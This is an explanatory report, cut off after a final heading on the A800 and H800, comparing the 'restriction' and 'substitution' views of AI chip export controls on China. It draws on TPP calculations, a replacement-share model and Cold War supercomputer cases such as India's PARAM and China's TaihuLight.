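# AI chip export controls: restricting access versus expecting buyers to find other suppliers

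## What the two views say and how to compare them

AI chip export controls are government rules on who may buy the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The United States has the broadest controls, aimed mainly at China. In October 2022, the US government banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as the A100, which Nvidia had released two years earlier. It has tightened, loosened and rewritten the rules several times since.

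Much of the debate over these controls is about what a capable buyer does after being refused chips. The restriction view holds that selectively denying advanced chips keeps a rival's computing power ("compute") well below what it would otherwise be, for long enough to matter. The substitution view holds that capable buyers will get hardware from other suppliers that is less efficient but good enough for their aims. The two camps want much the same thing. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said on *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that both sides care about who leads in AI but disagree about how to get there.

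### Chips, makers and licences

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a chip as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. AI developers mostly use graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do very large numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* uses "GPU" and "AI chip" interchangeably, as do most people in this debate.

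AI developers use chips for training, inference and research. To train a model, a developer links thousands of chips and runs them together for a long time. Inference means running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the biggest models now use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, not for training or serving its public models.

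Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC is China's leading manufacturer. American rules bar Chinese designers from ordering advanced AI chips from TSMC, and American and allied rules keep the most advanced chipmaking tools out of China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that SMIC was stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and they have not been allowed to sell it to China as a separate product since December 2024.

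The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to send a listed chip to a listed destination must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal, and others case by case, weighing each on its facts. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and that the buyer screens whoever uses the chips remotely. A licence can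 therefore limit how many chips a buyer gets as well as how good they are.

### Measuring a chip

BIS grades chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which it defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The datasheet figure already includes the doubling, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

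Nvidia (2021) lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, about 4 percent over the threshold. The 8-bit figure of 624 trillion, multiplied by 8, gives the same result. For the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the limits for China, Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gave 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion for the H200, but that figure is for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, and BIS counts only dense ones. The dense figure is half that, 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Using the sparse figure would give 31,664 and wrongly put the H200 over the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in 2026 with that chip in mind.

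| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB, SXM version) | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 (SXM version) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |

In 2023 BIS also added a lower threshold, a TPP of 1,600, for chips that pack their performance into a small area. Without it, a buyer could have matched the performance of a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H200 at almost ten times the permitted level, which is consistent with the 1,600 threshold. The H200 is a little over three times the 4,800 threshold.

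TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which is listed in the last column of the table. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves on and off the processor, and for inference it often matters more than raw calculation. The H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but twice its bandwidth. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, Miller's fellow guest on ChinaTalk, called this a "neat trick" because Nvidia had maximised the specification that BIS did not control. The 2026 rule also sets a bandwidth ceiling.

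Datasheets also overstate the performance of some chips more than others. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which is closely related to the H200. But according to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of the H100's performance.

### The case for restriction

McGuire gives the argument for restricting access in its strongest form. What a country can do with AI depends on its aggregate compute, which is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Leading developers need more and more compute, and the amount used in the largest training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, which leaves hardware as the American advantage. Hardware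 is hard to copy because the best chips depend on tools and factories that the United States and its allies can keep Chinese firms from using. Huawei is trying to compensate by making more chips of lower quality, but McGuire argues that it cannot make nearly enough of them and that Chinese demand is growing faster than Chinese output.

The conclusion assumes that an American chip sold to China adds to the buyer's total compute. It does if Chinese firms already buy every Ascend that Huawei can finish, because an H200 is then an additional chip. If they would have bought an Ascend instead, most of the gain from the sale disappears, and so does most of the harm from refusing it.

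Some of the evidence for this chain is weaker than the rest. McGuire compares company roadmaps, and he infers from Huawei's that SMIC could be struggling, because the next chip has a lower TPP than the current one. A roadmap is also a poor guide to what a manufacturer will achieve several years out.

### The case for expecting substitution

The rival argument is that a company refused American chips still has money and needs compute, so it will buy chips that are good enough from another supplier. Refusal also gives Chinese chipmakers a large home market without Nvidia, which they could not have won in open competition. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, warns of this opening for Chinese competitors. They can use the revenue to improve their chips, and their users find the faults in the software. Over enough years the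 gap with American chips narrows, and by then the American seller has lost the revenue and the influence that comes from having Chinese engineers build on its products.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the law-and-economics research centre ICLE, collects several statements of the view that buyers will find other suppliers. The technology writer Ben Thompson thinks that denying access to chips sows "the seeds for competition" in an industry the United States dominates. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects that "China will win because of these restrictions long-term", unless AI does something decisive first.

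Beijing's own conduct is evidence here, but people interpret it in opposite ways. In August 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the H20, and in September the Chinese government told its firms not to buy Nvidia's products. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the Chinese government prefers domestic chips even when they lag, so the American ban had been giving China what it wanted. McGuire thinks the instruction was almost certainly a bargaining ploy to get better chips. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* shows that Chinese commentators were split over the H200. One camp wanted the fastest chips immediately to advance AI. The other cited the H20 as proof that Washington can withdraw access after granting it, which is a reason to build domestic chips whether or not American ones are on sale.

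### The forecast and the policy

The substitution view is a forecast that buyers denied chips will find other suppliers. People often pair it with a policy of selling to those buyers, but that policy does not follow from the forecast alone.

The whole purpose of a restriction can be to impose extra cost and delay on the buyer. When BIS revised the controls in 2023, for example, one commenter told it that China could probably make the advanced chips it needed, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". BIS did not dispute the forecast, but answered that advanced chips were critical to China's most advanced weapons and to the supercomputers that help design them. It conceded to another commenter that the controls might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill gaps in the market, and promised to watch for that, but it kept the controls.

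Heim takes the same position more openly. He said on ChinaTalk that Huawei "will get better" and that there is no going back on that, but he still opposed the H20 sales because he expected a massive gap in the meantime. Thompson shares much of this forecast but would drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on chipmaking equipment, which would slow the production of substitutes.

The case for selling also depends on the premise that sales hold back China's domestic alternative. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of getting China addicted to American technology, and Miller asked in response how addicted the Chinese are willing to become. Heim doubted that the approach would work. He argued that phone processors push SMIC's technology forward whatever happens to AI chips, and that a company has to go through the difficulty of leaving Nvidia's software only once. He gave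 the example of Volkswagen, which sold cars in China for decades without stopping the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD. If he is right, the forecast that buyers will find other suppliers is true but weakens the case for selling, because the buyers will switch anyway and will have had the better chips while they prepared. The official argument for the 2026 rule is vague enough to avoid this problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

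### Where else a buyer can go

"Elsewhere" covers four routes. A buyer's country can make its own chips, as China does through Huawei and SMIC. A buyer can turn to a rival foreign supplier outside the control, and trade lawyers call it backfill when that supplier takes the sales the controlled one has lost. A buyer can also get legally exported American chips that it is not allowed to have, for instance through a company in a third country, which is called diversion. Under remote access, a buyer pays to use American chips in a data centre abroad without owning or importing them. This was legal for Chinese companies when McGuire wrote in December 2025.

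Strictly speaking, only home production and rival suppliers count as substitution. Diverted and rented chips are still made by Nvidia, and a government can try to stop the flow by enforcing its rules better or changing them. A Chinese company that trains its model on Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia has escaped the control, but it hasn't shown that China can do without Nvidia. Heim even recommends renting out chips as safer than selling them outright, because the owner can cut the customer off.

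Chinese buyers of AI chips have little room to switch to rival suppliers. AMD and Google are American, and BIS extends its jurisdiction to many foreign products that incorporate American technology. Switching matters more for buyers in other countries, who could turn to Huawei. US export law has an old test for such cases, called foreign availability, which is met when a comparable product exists in sufficient quantity outside the control.

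A single chip can also combine the routes. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made processors for Huawei's Ascend line in 2023 and 2024, and Heim says that China smuggles HBM. An Ascend with a Taiwanese processor and Korean memory counts as Chinese in the sales figures, but its sale is weak evidence of how many more China could make alone.

### The replacement share

The restriction view and the substitution view can both be partly right, so it helps to ask how much of the denied compute a buyer makes up. Call that fraction the replacement share:

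Replacement share = (substitute chips × their effective performance) ÷ (denied chips × their performance)

This measure extends the assumption behind the 2022 controls, which CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* summarises as "performance = quality × quantity", and is not an official statistic. It is used alongside the efficiency penalty, meaning the extra chips, electricity, money or engineering needed to do the same work on substitute hardware.

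In an invented example, a buyer wants 1,000,000 chips, each with a performance of 1, but the seller's government blocks the sale. A substitute exists with an effective performance of 0.4. If the supply of substitutes is unlimited, the buyer orders 2,500,000 of them, and the replacement share is (2,500,000 × 0.4) ÷ (1,000,000 × 1), or 100 percent. The control has not reduced the buyer's compute, but it has imposed an efficiency penalty of 1,500,000 extra chips and, if each substitute draws as much power as an original chip, two and a half times the electricity. A rich buyer with plenty of electricity can absorb that penalty.

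If the factories can make only 500,000 substitutes, the share falls to 20 percent. Better engineering that raises performance to 0.5 would lift the share only to 25 percent. To reach 100 percent under the same cap, the substitute would have to be twice as fast as the chip it replaces. Quantity can make up for lower quality only if factories can produce enough chips, which is why Heim calls quantity "way more important" than quality and why estimates of Chinese chip output matter so much in the dispute.

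It is hard to put real numbers into the formula. The substitute should be counted at its measured performance rather than its datasheet figure; using the Ascend 910C's 80 percent of TPP instead of its 60 percent of performance would overstate the share by a third. The share also depends on the workload. An H20 replaces 15 percent of an H200's TPP and 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it is a poor substitute for training but a decent one for much inference. The denominator is a guess about what buyers would purchase without controls. Carnegie cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million H200-class chips in a year if nothing stopped it. The numerator should include only the substitutes that a buyer takes *because of* the refusal, since Chinese cloud companies were buying some Ascends as a hedge even while Nvidia was still selling to them.

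### How long the gap has to last

A replacement share describes only one moment. If the capped supply of substitutes in the invented case doubles every year while the number of denied chips grows by half, the share rises from 20 percent to 27 after one year and 36 after two, and passes 100 during the sixth. If demand also doubles every year, the share stays at 20 percent, even though the factories ship more chips each year. McGuire thinks China's position is worse than that, with output growing linearly and demand exponentially.

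The value of a six-year gap depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and armies, which ICLE's brief treats as the central question in the dispute. If that happens within two or three years, a country that is short of chips now will still be short of them then, and it will be unable to run the models at scale even if it has copied them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and favours strict controls, suggested that such systems could come in 2026 or 2027. If they take ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chips by then, and the controls will have cost American firms sales and given Chinese firms a reason to develop chips faster.

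Heim accepts much of this. He said that if AI does not prove decisive within about five years, the dispute over the H20 will not have mattered much, because chips improve so fast that nobody will care about that one by then. He was unsure whether AI would prove decisive, and chose restriction to limit the worst outcomes.

The replacement share matters as well as the dates. If it is near 100 percent, a control does little even if powerful AI is a year away. An early shortage may also have effects that last after it ends. Carnegie expects a lead in compute to have compounding returns, because more chips make for better products, which bring in revenue for more research. Huawei's protected home market can compound in the same way, with revenue from one generation of Ascend chips funding the next.

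## Supercomputer controls and what denied buyers did, 1979 to 2016

American officials and computer makers had this argument about supercomputers during the Cold War. Supercomputers were the fastest machines of their day and could forecast the weather, break codes and help design nuclear weapons. The United States coordinated its controls with its allies through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 to keep Western technology out of the Soviet bloc. It needed their cooperation because refusing a sale would achieve little if another country sold the buyer the same machine.

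### The foreign availability test

The *Export Administration Act of 1979* turned this worry into the foreign availability test, building on similar wording that the U.S. Congress had adopted in 1977. The Act contained two versions of the test. Under section 4(c), the president was not to control goods that other countries supplied without restriction, in significant quantities and "comparable in quality" to American ones. Under section 5(f), which covered national security licences, the test was whether the target country could in fact get the goods "in sufficient quantity and of sufficient quality" to make the licence requirement ineffective.

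These versions can give different answers. A foreign computer half as fast as an American one is not comparable in quality, but its quality is sufficient if that speed is enough to design the missile. Section 5(f) is therefore closer to the substitution view, which is about whether hardware is good enough. "Sufficient quantity" also depends on the purpose, since three machines might be enough for a weapons laboratory but useless to an industry.

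Congress accepted that buyers could defeat a control by turning to other suppliers, but it made exporters prove that the goods were available elsewhere. If the Commerce Secretary found that they were, the department had to stop requiring a licence for as long as that remained true. The finding needed reliable evidence, such as a physical examination or intelligence reports, and an exporter's unsupported word did not count. The president could keep the control on national security grounds, but then had to start negotiating with the other supplying governments to cut off the alternative supply.

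The test is still in the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an item as available to a country if the country makes it or can get it from a third country.

Japan is an example of how negotiation could work. When Japanese firms began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, the United States persuaded Japan to regulate exports jointly, and the two governments reached an arrangement in 1984.

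### India's Cray

India ran into these controls in the mid-1980s, when it tried to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while weaker ones took more than 150. American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it for weapons. Talks over safeguards were deadlocked for a year because India thought American operators and surprise inspections would infringe its sovereignty. India also considered a Japanese machine, but in November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing for the sale.

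India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled in October 1987 for the single-processor X-MP/14, in a deal that Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put at $20 million. The government defended the deal in a written answer in the upper house of India's parliament, Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), saying that the smaller machine met India's needs and had the same processors as the larger one, only with less capacity.

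The United States sold India a supercomputer, but withheld the better model and restricted the use of the one it sold. *Fray over Cray*, by Martin and Raghuram, says that the machine stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States had barred its use for space and nuclear research. The popular version is instead that the United States refused India a supercomputer and India built its own. *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by C-DAC, the government centre that built the Indian machine, likewise says that the sale "is denied".

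### The PARAM 8000

India set up C-DAC, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, in August 1988, ten months after the Cray deal. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, attributes the programme to the delays in getting the Cray and a firm belief that India could develop the technology itself. C-DAC had three years to build a machine with a peak speed of 1,000 megaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations a second. Its budget was 375 million rupees, about $27 million at the 1988 exchange rate. Patnaik's conversion, about $12 million, is too low and makes the budget look like the price of one Cray.

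India could not manufacture a fast processor, so C-DAC linked 256 slow ones. It used transputers, chips from the British company Inmos with built-in communication links that made them easy to connect. Geospatial World notes that the American embargo did not cover them because they were English. Each could do 4.25 million operations a second, for a combined 1,088 million, just over the target. C-DAC delivered the machine, the PARAM 8000, in the summer of 1991, after about 300 person-years of work.

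The peak figure assumes that every processor is busy all the time. In practice, a programmer had to divide each problem into pieces, and the processors lost time passing data to each other. Patnaik reports that the PARAM 8000 sustained 100 to 200 megaflops in real applications, or 10 to 20 percent of its peak.

A single X-MP processor had a peak speed of a little over 200 megaflops, so the two-processor X-MP/24 that India wanted had a peak of a little over 400. The PARAM's peak was more than twice that. In practice, its performance was probably closer to that of the one-processor Cray the United States had sold India than to that of the X-MP/24 it had withheld, because Crays were easier to program efficiently and ran well on a wider range of problems. India had needed almost four years to reach that level, and the X-MP was a 1982 design that Cray had already replaced.

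The Indian PARAM was far cheaper, however, at $350,000 compared with $10 million for a basic Cray, according to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993). A buyer with a suitable problem and patient programmers might well have preferred the PARAM even without export controls.

### What the refusal caused

Indian engineers were already working on parallel computers before the Cray deal. The first Indian multiprocessor was probably a four-processor machine from 1986, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Going from four processors to 256 was a large step, and C-DAC probably would not have got its money and its deadline without the quarrel over the Cray. The refusal seems to have made the Indian programme larger and faster, though engineers there already had the idea.

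Cray built a $10 million machine for a second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the Bush administration spent two years arguing over safeguards. India withdrew from the deal in December 1992, when it already had a substitute, the PARAM. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray, a ratio that seems to compare peak speeds.

Supporters and opponents of the controls both said India's development of its own supercomputer proved them right. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, said the government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers. Gary Milhollin, who ran a think tank that campaigned against nuclear proliferation, said the fact that India had to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". He argued that a country need not sell a buyer a better weapon just because the buyer can already make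 an inferior one.

The general arguments for and against controls were just as familiar. A 1990 opinion piece in The Washington Post warned that supercomputer sales to Brazil, India and Israel would help secret nuclear and missile programmes. IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argued that controls often just took business from American producers, and cited a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that they cost exporters $9.3 billion a year.

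Kjaer was right that India would buy fewer Crays, but the new competitor, C-DAC, stayed small. It had sold about 30 PARAMs by October 1996, four of them abroad, according to Martin and Raghuram. By then Washington had relaxed its rules and Cray had returned to the Indian market with much better machines. V. P. Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, complained that the Americans now wanted to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing.

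India designed its own replacement for the American computer but still depended on foreign chips. C-DAC found the transputer underpowered and in 1992 switched to an American processor, Intel's i860. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* describes how later PARAMs used processors from Sun and then IBM, both also American companies.

### Could anyone still control a supercomputer?

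The i860 was an ordinary commercial product, and by the mid-1990s manufacturers everywhere were building fast computers from such parts. This made it hard to distinguish supercomputers from other computers. Regulators had chosen to use composite theoretical performance, which was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and adjusted, like today's TPP, for the length of the numbers being processed. The supercomputer threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1991 and 1,500 in 1994, and manufacturers complained that their workstations kept exceeding it.

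The US government commissioned Goodman and colleagues to work out where the line should be. They argued that a control makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Some important national security problems need high-performance computers.
2. Countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make them possible to control.

They then used these premises to set a lower and an upper bound for the threshold. The lower bound is the performance of the best machine that a country of concern can get despite the rules, either by building it at home or by buying a Western model that nobody can keep track of. The upper bound is the performance needed by the least demanding military application that requires more than the lower bound. A threshold between the two denies the country the performance it needs for that application. If the lower bound exceeds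 the needs of every application of concern, no useful threshold exists.

Whether a Western machine could be controlled depended partly on its size, its price, how many the maker had sold and whether dealers sold it. Ease of upgrading was especially important. A customer could buy a two-processor Silicon Graphics machine for $128,000, legally and without a licence, and later add processor boards until it matched the 18-processor version that cost $1.2 million, and the maker might never find out. Goodman and colleagues judged that a model of this kind became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when a second-hand market had developed.

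They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Important military applications clustered at about 7,000 and 10,000, so a threshold could still be set between the lower bound and those applications, but not for long.

Nobody could control clusters of ordinary workstations either, but they did not set this bound because their networks were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces and badly on those, such as weather prediction, whose pieces constantly need each other's results. Goodman and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to treat a cluster as equal to a supercomputer with the same total MTOPS, though they expected the difference to shrink.

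In January 1996 the Clinton administration let civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia purchase computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Military buyers still needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS. China had received 77 high-performance computers without individual licences by September 1997, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17.

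GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) challenged the basis for the change. GAO found that Goodman and colleagues had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. They had not calculated what tracking would cost, and their estimate of how many units would make it difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO then applied the foreign availability test from the 1979 Act and concluded that countries like China could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American sources. American firms dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. China's own machines reached perhaps 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, but these were few and of lower quality. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept.

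GAO asked whether a buyer could get a comparable computer from another supplier and found that it mostly could not. Goodman and colleagues at Stanford were more worried that the buyer would get an American computer despite the controls. In today's terms, GAO had good evidence against substitution but addressed diversion much less.

The licensing threshold for countries such as China continued to rise, reaching 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, almost a thousand times its 1991 level (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Congress had tried to slow the increases by requiring exporters to give advance notice of sales and officials to inspect machines after delivery. But by 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rule. The Stanford team's forecast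 was right about the direction, though its evidence was thin.

### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

China had been building supercomputers since 1978, when the military's National University of Defense Technology in Changsha set out to make a machine like the Cray-1. In 2013 the same university completed Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. It ran on 80,000 Intel processors, and its builders planned to roughly double its peak speed with newer Intel chips.

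The Commerce Department stopped the upgrade by telling Intel in August 2014 that the chips needed an export licence and then refusing to grant one. In February 2015 it added the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, saying it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were being used for work on nuclear explosives.

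In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard ranking. It used 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 chips and no Intel processors. Many people saw it as China's response to the refusal.

The ranking uses a benchmark called Linpack, in which a computer solves a huge, dense system of linear equations. The processor can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so slow memory has little effect on performance. Another benchmark, HPCG, uses equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, as in many engineering simulations. The processor does little arithmetic on each number, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

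| Machine | Peak (petaflops) | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 (Intel processors, 2013) | 54.9 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.1% |
| Sunway TaihuLight (Chinese processors, 2016) | 125.4 | 93.0 | 0.37 | 0.3% |

All supercomputers score far lower on HPCG than on Linpack, but TaihuLight's score dropped much more than most. It was 2.7 times as fast as Tianhe-2 on Linpack and about a third slower on HPCG. Its designers had paired a fast processor with cheap, slow memory. To keep the processor busy, a program had to perform about 22 operations for every byte it fetched from memory, compared with about seven for Intel's accelerator of the same year. Better software later raised TaihuLight's HPCG score to 0.48 petaflops, still below Tianhe-2's.

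This was an efficiency penalty, but only on some kinds of work. TaihuLight, the Chinese substitute, did about three times as much Linpack arithmetic per watt as Tianhe-2. The penalty therefore didn't appear on Linpack, although the HPCG results suggested that China had gone backwards.

China would have built TaihuLight even if Washington had not refused Intel a licence, though the refusal may have brought its engineers more money and attention. TaihuLight's SW26010 processor belongs to the ShenWei family, which dates from the 2000s, and in 2011 China built a smaller supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, from about 8,700 ShenWei processors. A new processor takes years to design, so engineers who had a machine with 40,960 SW26010s running by June 2016 must have been well into the work before the refusal.

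Tianhe-2 is a better test because it was the machine denied the chips. The university replaced the Intel accelerators with its own, the Matrix-2000, and kept the Intel main processors it already had. The upgraded machine entered the ranking in June 2018 with 61.4 petaflops on Linpack and a peak of about 100, close to the original goal. The refusal had probably delayed the project by two to three years. Even here, the replacement was only partly a response to the refusal, since the university presented its accelerator publicly in July 2015, only months after the refusal became known.

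### From supercomputers to AI chips

These cases suggest that a capable state will fund a substitute, often one its engineers have already started, and that the substitute will arrive a few years late and do some kinds of work badly. They are much weaker evidence of how many substitutes the state can make. TaihuLight, once the fastest computer in the world, needed only 40,960 processors. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted Chinese demand would be more than 2 million H200-class chips a year, enough for about fifty machines of that size. A country can therefore have its own world-leading supercomputer and still have a very low replacement share in AI.

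Buyers also have fewer alternative suppliers now. India got around a control on finished computers by buying processors from Inmos in Britain and then from American firms. Today's controls cover AI chips, their memory and the tools for making them, and so few companies make any of these that a Chinese buyer has no supplier comparable to Inmos. China's supercomputer designers had much more freedom in 2016 than its AI chip designers have now. The United States did not add the design centre behind the SW26010 to the Entity List until 2021.

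Time may also help denied buyers less in AI than it did with supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing power needed for a given military problem tends to fall as methods improve, so a buyer whose machines improve slowly eventually has enough. This should also hold for an AI system of a fixed level of ability, but it does not hold for a race to build the most capable system, where the leaders' compute grows several-fold each year.

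AI chips look less controllable than the old Crays. A Cray weighed tons, and its maker installed it and knew where it was. Nvidia ships chips by the hundred thousand, in servers that a few people can lift, and often through other companies. By the Stanford team's criteria, they are very hard to track after sale. Concentrated manufacturing makes it difficult for China to find another maker of comparable chips, but it does not help export officers locate servers that resellers have already shipped.

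## The 2022 controls on China and the first tests of them, 2022 to 2024

The Biden administration abandoned the policy of steadily rising limits in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had used a "sliding scale" in export controls, which meant staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said advanced logic and memory chips were now so fundamental that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

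Three weeks later BIS set a limit for AI chips and gave no timetable for raising it. The supercomputer limit had risen almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002. If the new one stayed fixed, the gap between the best chip China could buy and the best chip on sale would widen with every generation. Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, objects to fixed thresholds in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, arguing that they soon become outdated in a fast-moving industry. But someone who wants the largest possible lead would see that as a reason to keep them fixed.

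### Why officials expected the controls to work

Officials were relying on chokepoints, stages of production that only a few firms can carry out. Besides TSMC and the three memory makers, these firms include ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the other advanced tools come from a few American and Japanese firms. BIS later described its targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China did not make. Chinese firms would have nowhere else to buy these items if the United States could get a handful of companies and governments to cooperate.

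Sullivan also cited the recent example of Russia, which the United States and its allies had cut off from chip sales after it invaded Ukraine. He said Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as prevent sales. But Russia was an easier target than China, which had a large chip industry and far more money to spend on it.

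The controls covered all of China and, unlike the 1996 rules, set no separate limit for civilian buyers. BIS argued that distinguishing civilian from military buyers no longer worked, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" directs civilian technology to the armed forces and sellers cannot tell where a product will end up. Triolo replies that every country's military draws on civilian technology, and that none has yet gained a decisive new capability from generative AI.

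### The rules of October 2022

BIS issued the rules on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later renamed TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Interconnect speed matters because the thousands of chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results. Slow connections had held back workstation clusters in the 1990s for the same reason.

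A separate rule covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems that deliver at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. TaihuLight had passed that speed in 2016. Sellers needed a licence even for many less powerful chips if they knew the chips were going into such a machine in China.

BIS also extended its authority over goods made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under American law if the factory used American technology, software or tools, as practically all advanced factories do. BIS applied a broad version of these rules to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the university that built Tianhe-2 and the centre that designed TaihuLight's processor.

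The rules took effect within days. When companies complained, BIS said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

### Controlling the machines that make chips

The rest of the October 2022 package covered chipmaking equipment, and this part matters most to the substitution view. Chip controls give Chinese chipmakers more customers, but equipment controls make it harder for them to supply those customers. Buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them only if factories produce enough, and the equipment controls are meant to limit how many they make.

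BIS required licences for certain advanced machines, and for a much wider range of goods going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. Triolo gives the cut-offs for advanced chips as 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips, 18 nanometres for working memory (DRAM) and 128 layers for storage memory (NAND). Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, even with foreign equipment. BIS could review applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies, while applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial.

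Triolo points out that nobody in the industry considered 16 or 14 nanometres advanced in 2022, when the leading chipmakers were producing at 7 and 5. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had already moved beyond that level. BIS was therefore trying to restrict a capability that China partly had, by cutting off new machines, spare parts and expert help.

China had never received an EUV machine, because the Dutch government had withheld permission to export them there since 2019. Chinese factories used the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. A DUV machine can print very fine lines if the factory builds each layer in several passes. Each pass takes time and has to line up with the last one, so costs rise and more chips come out faulty.

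### The A800, the H800 and the revision of 2023

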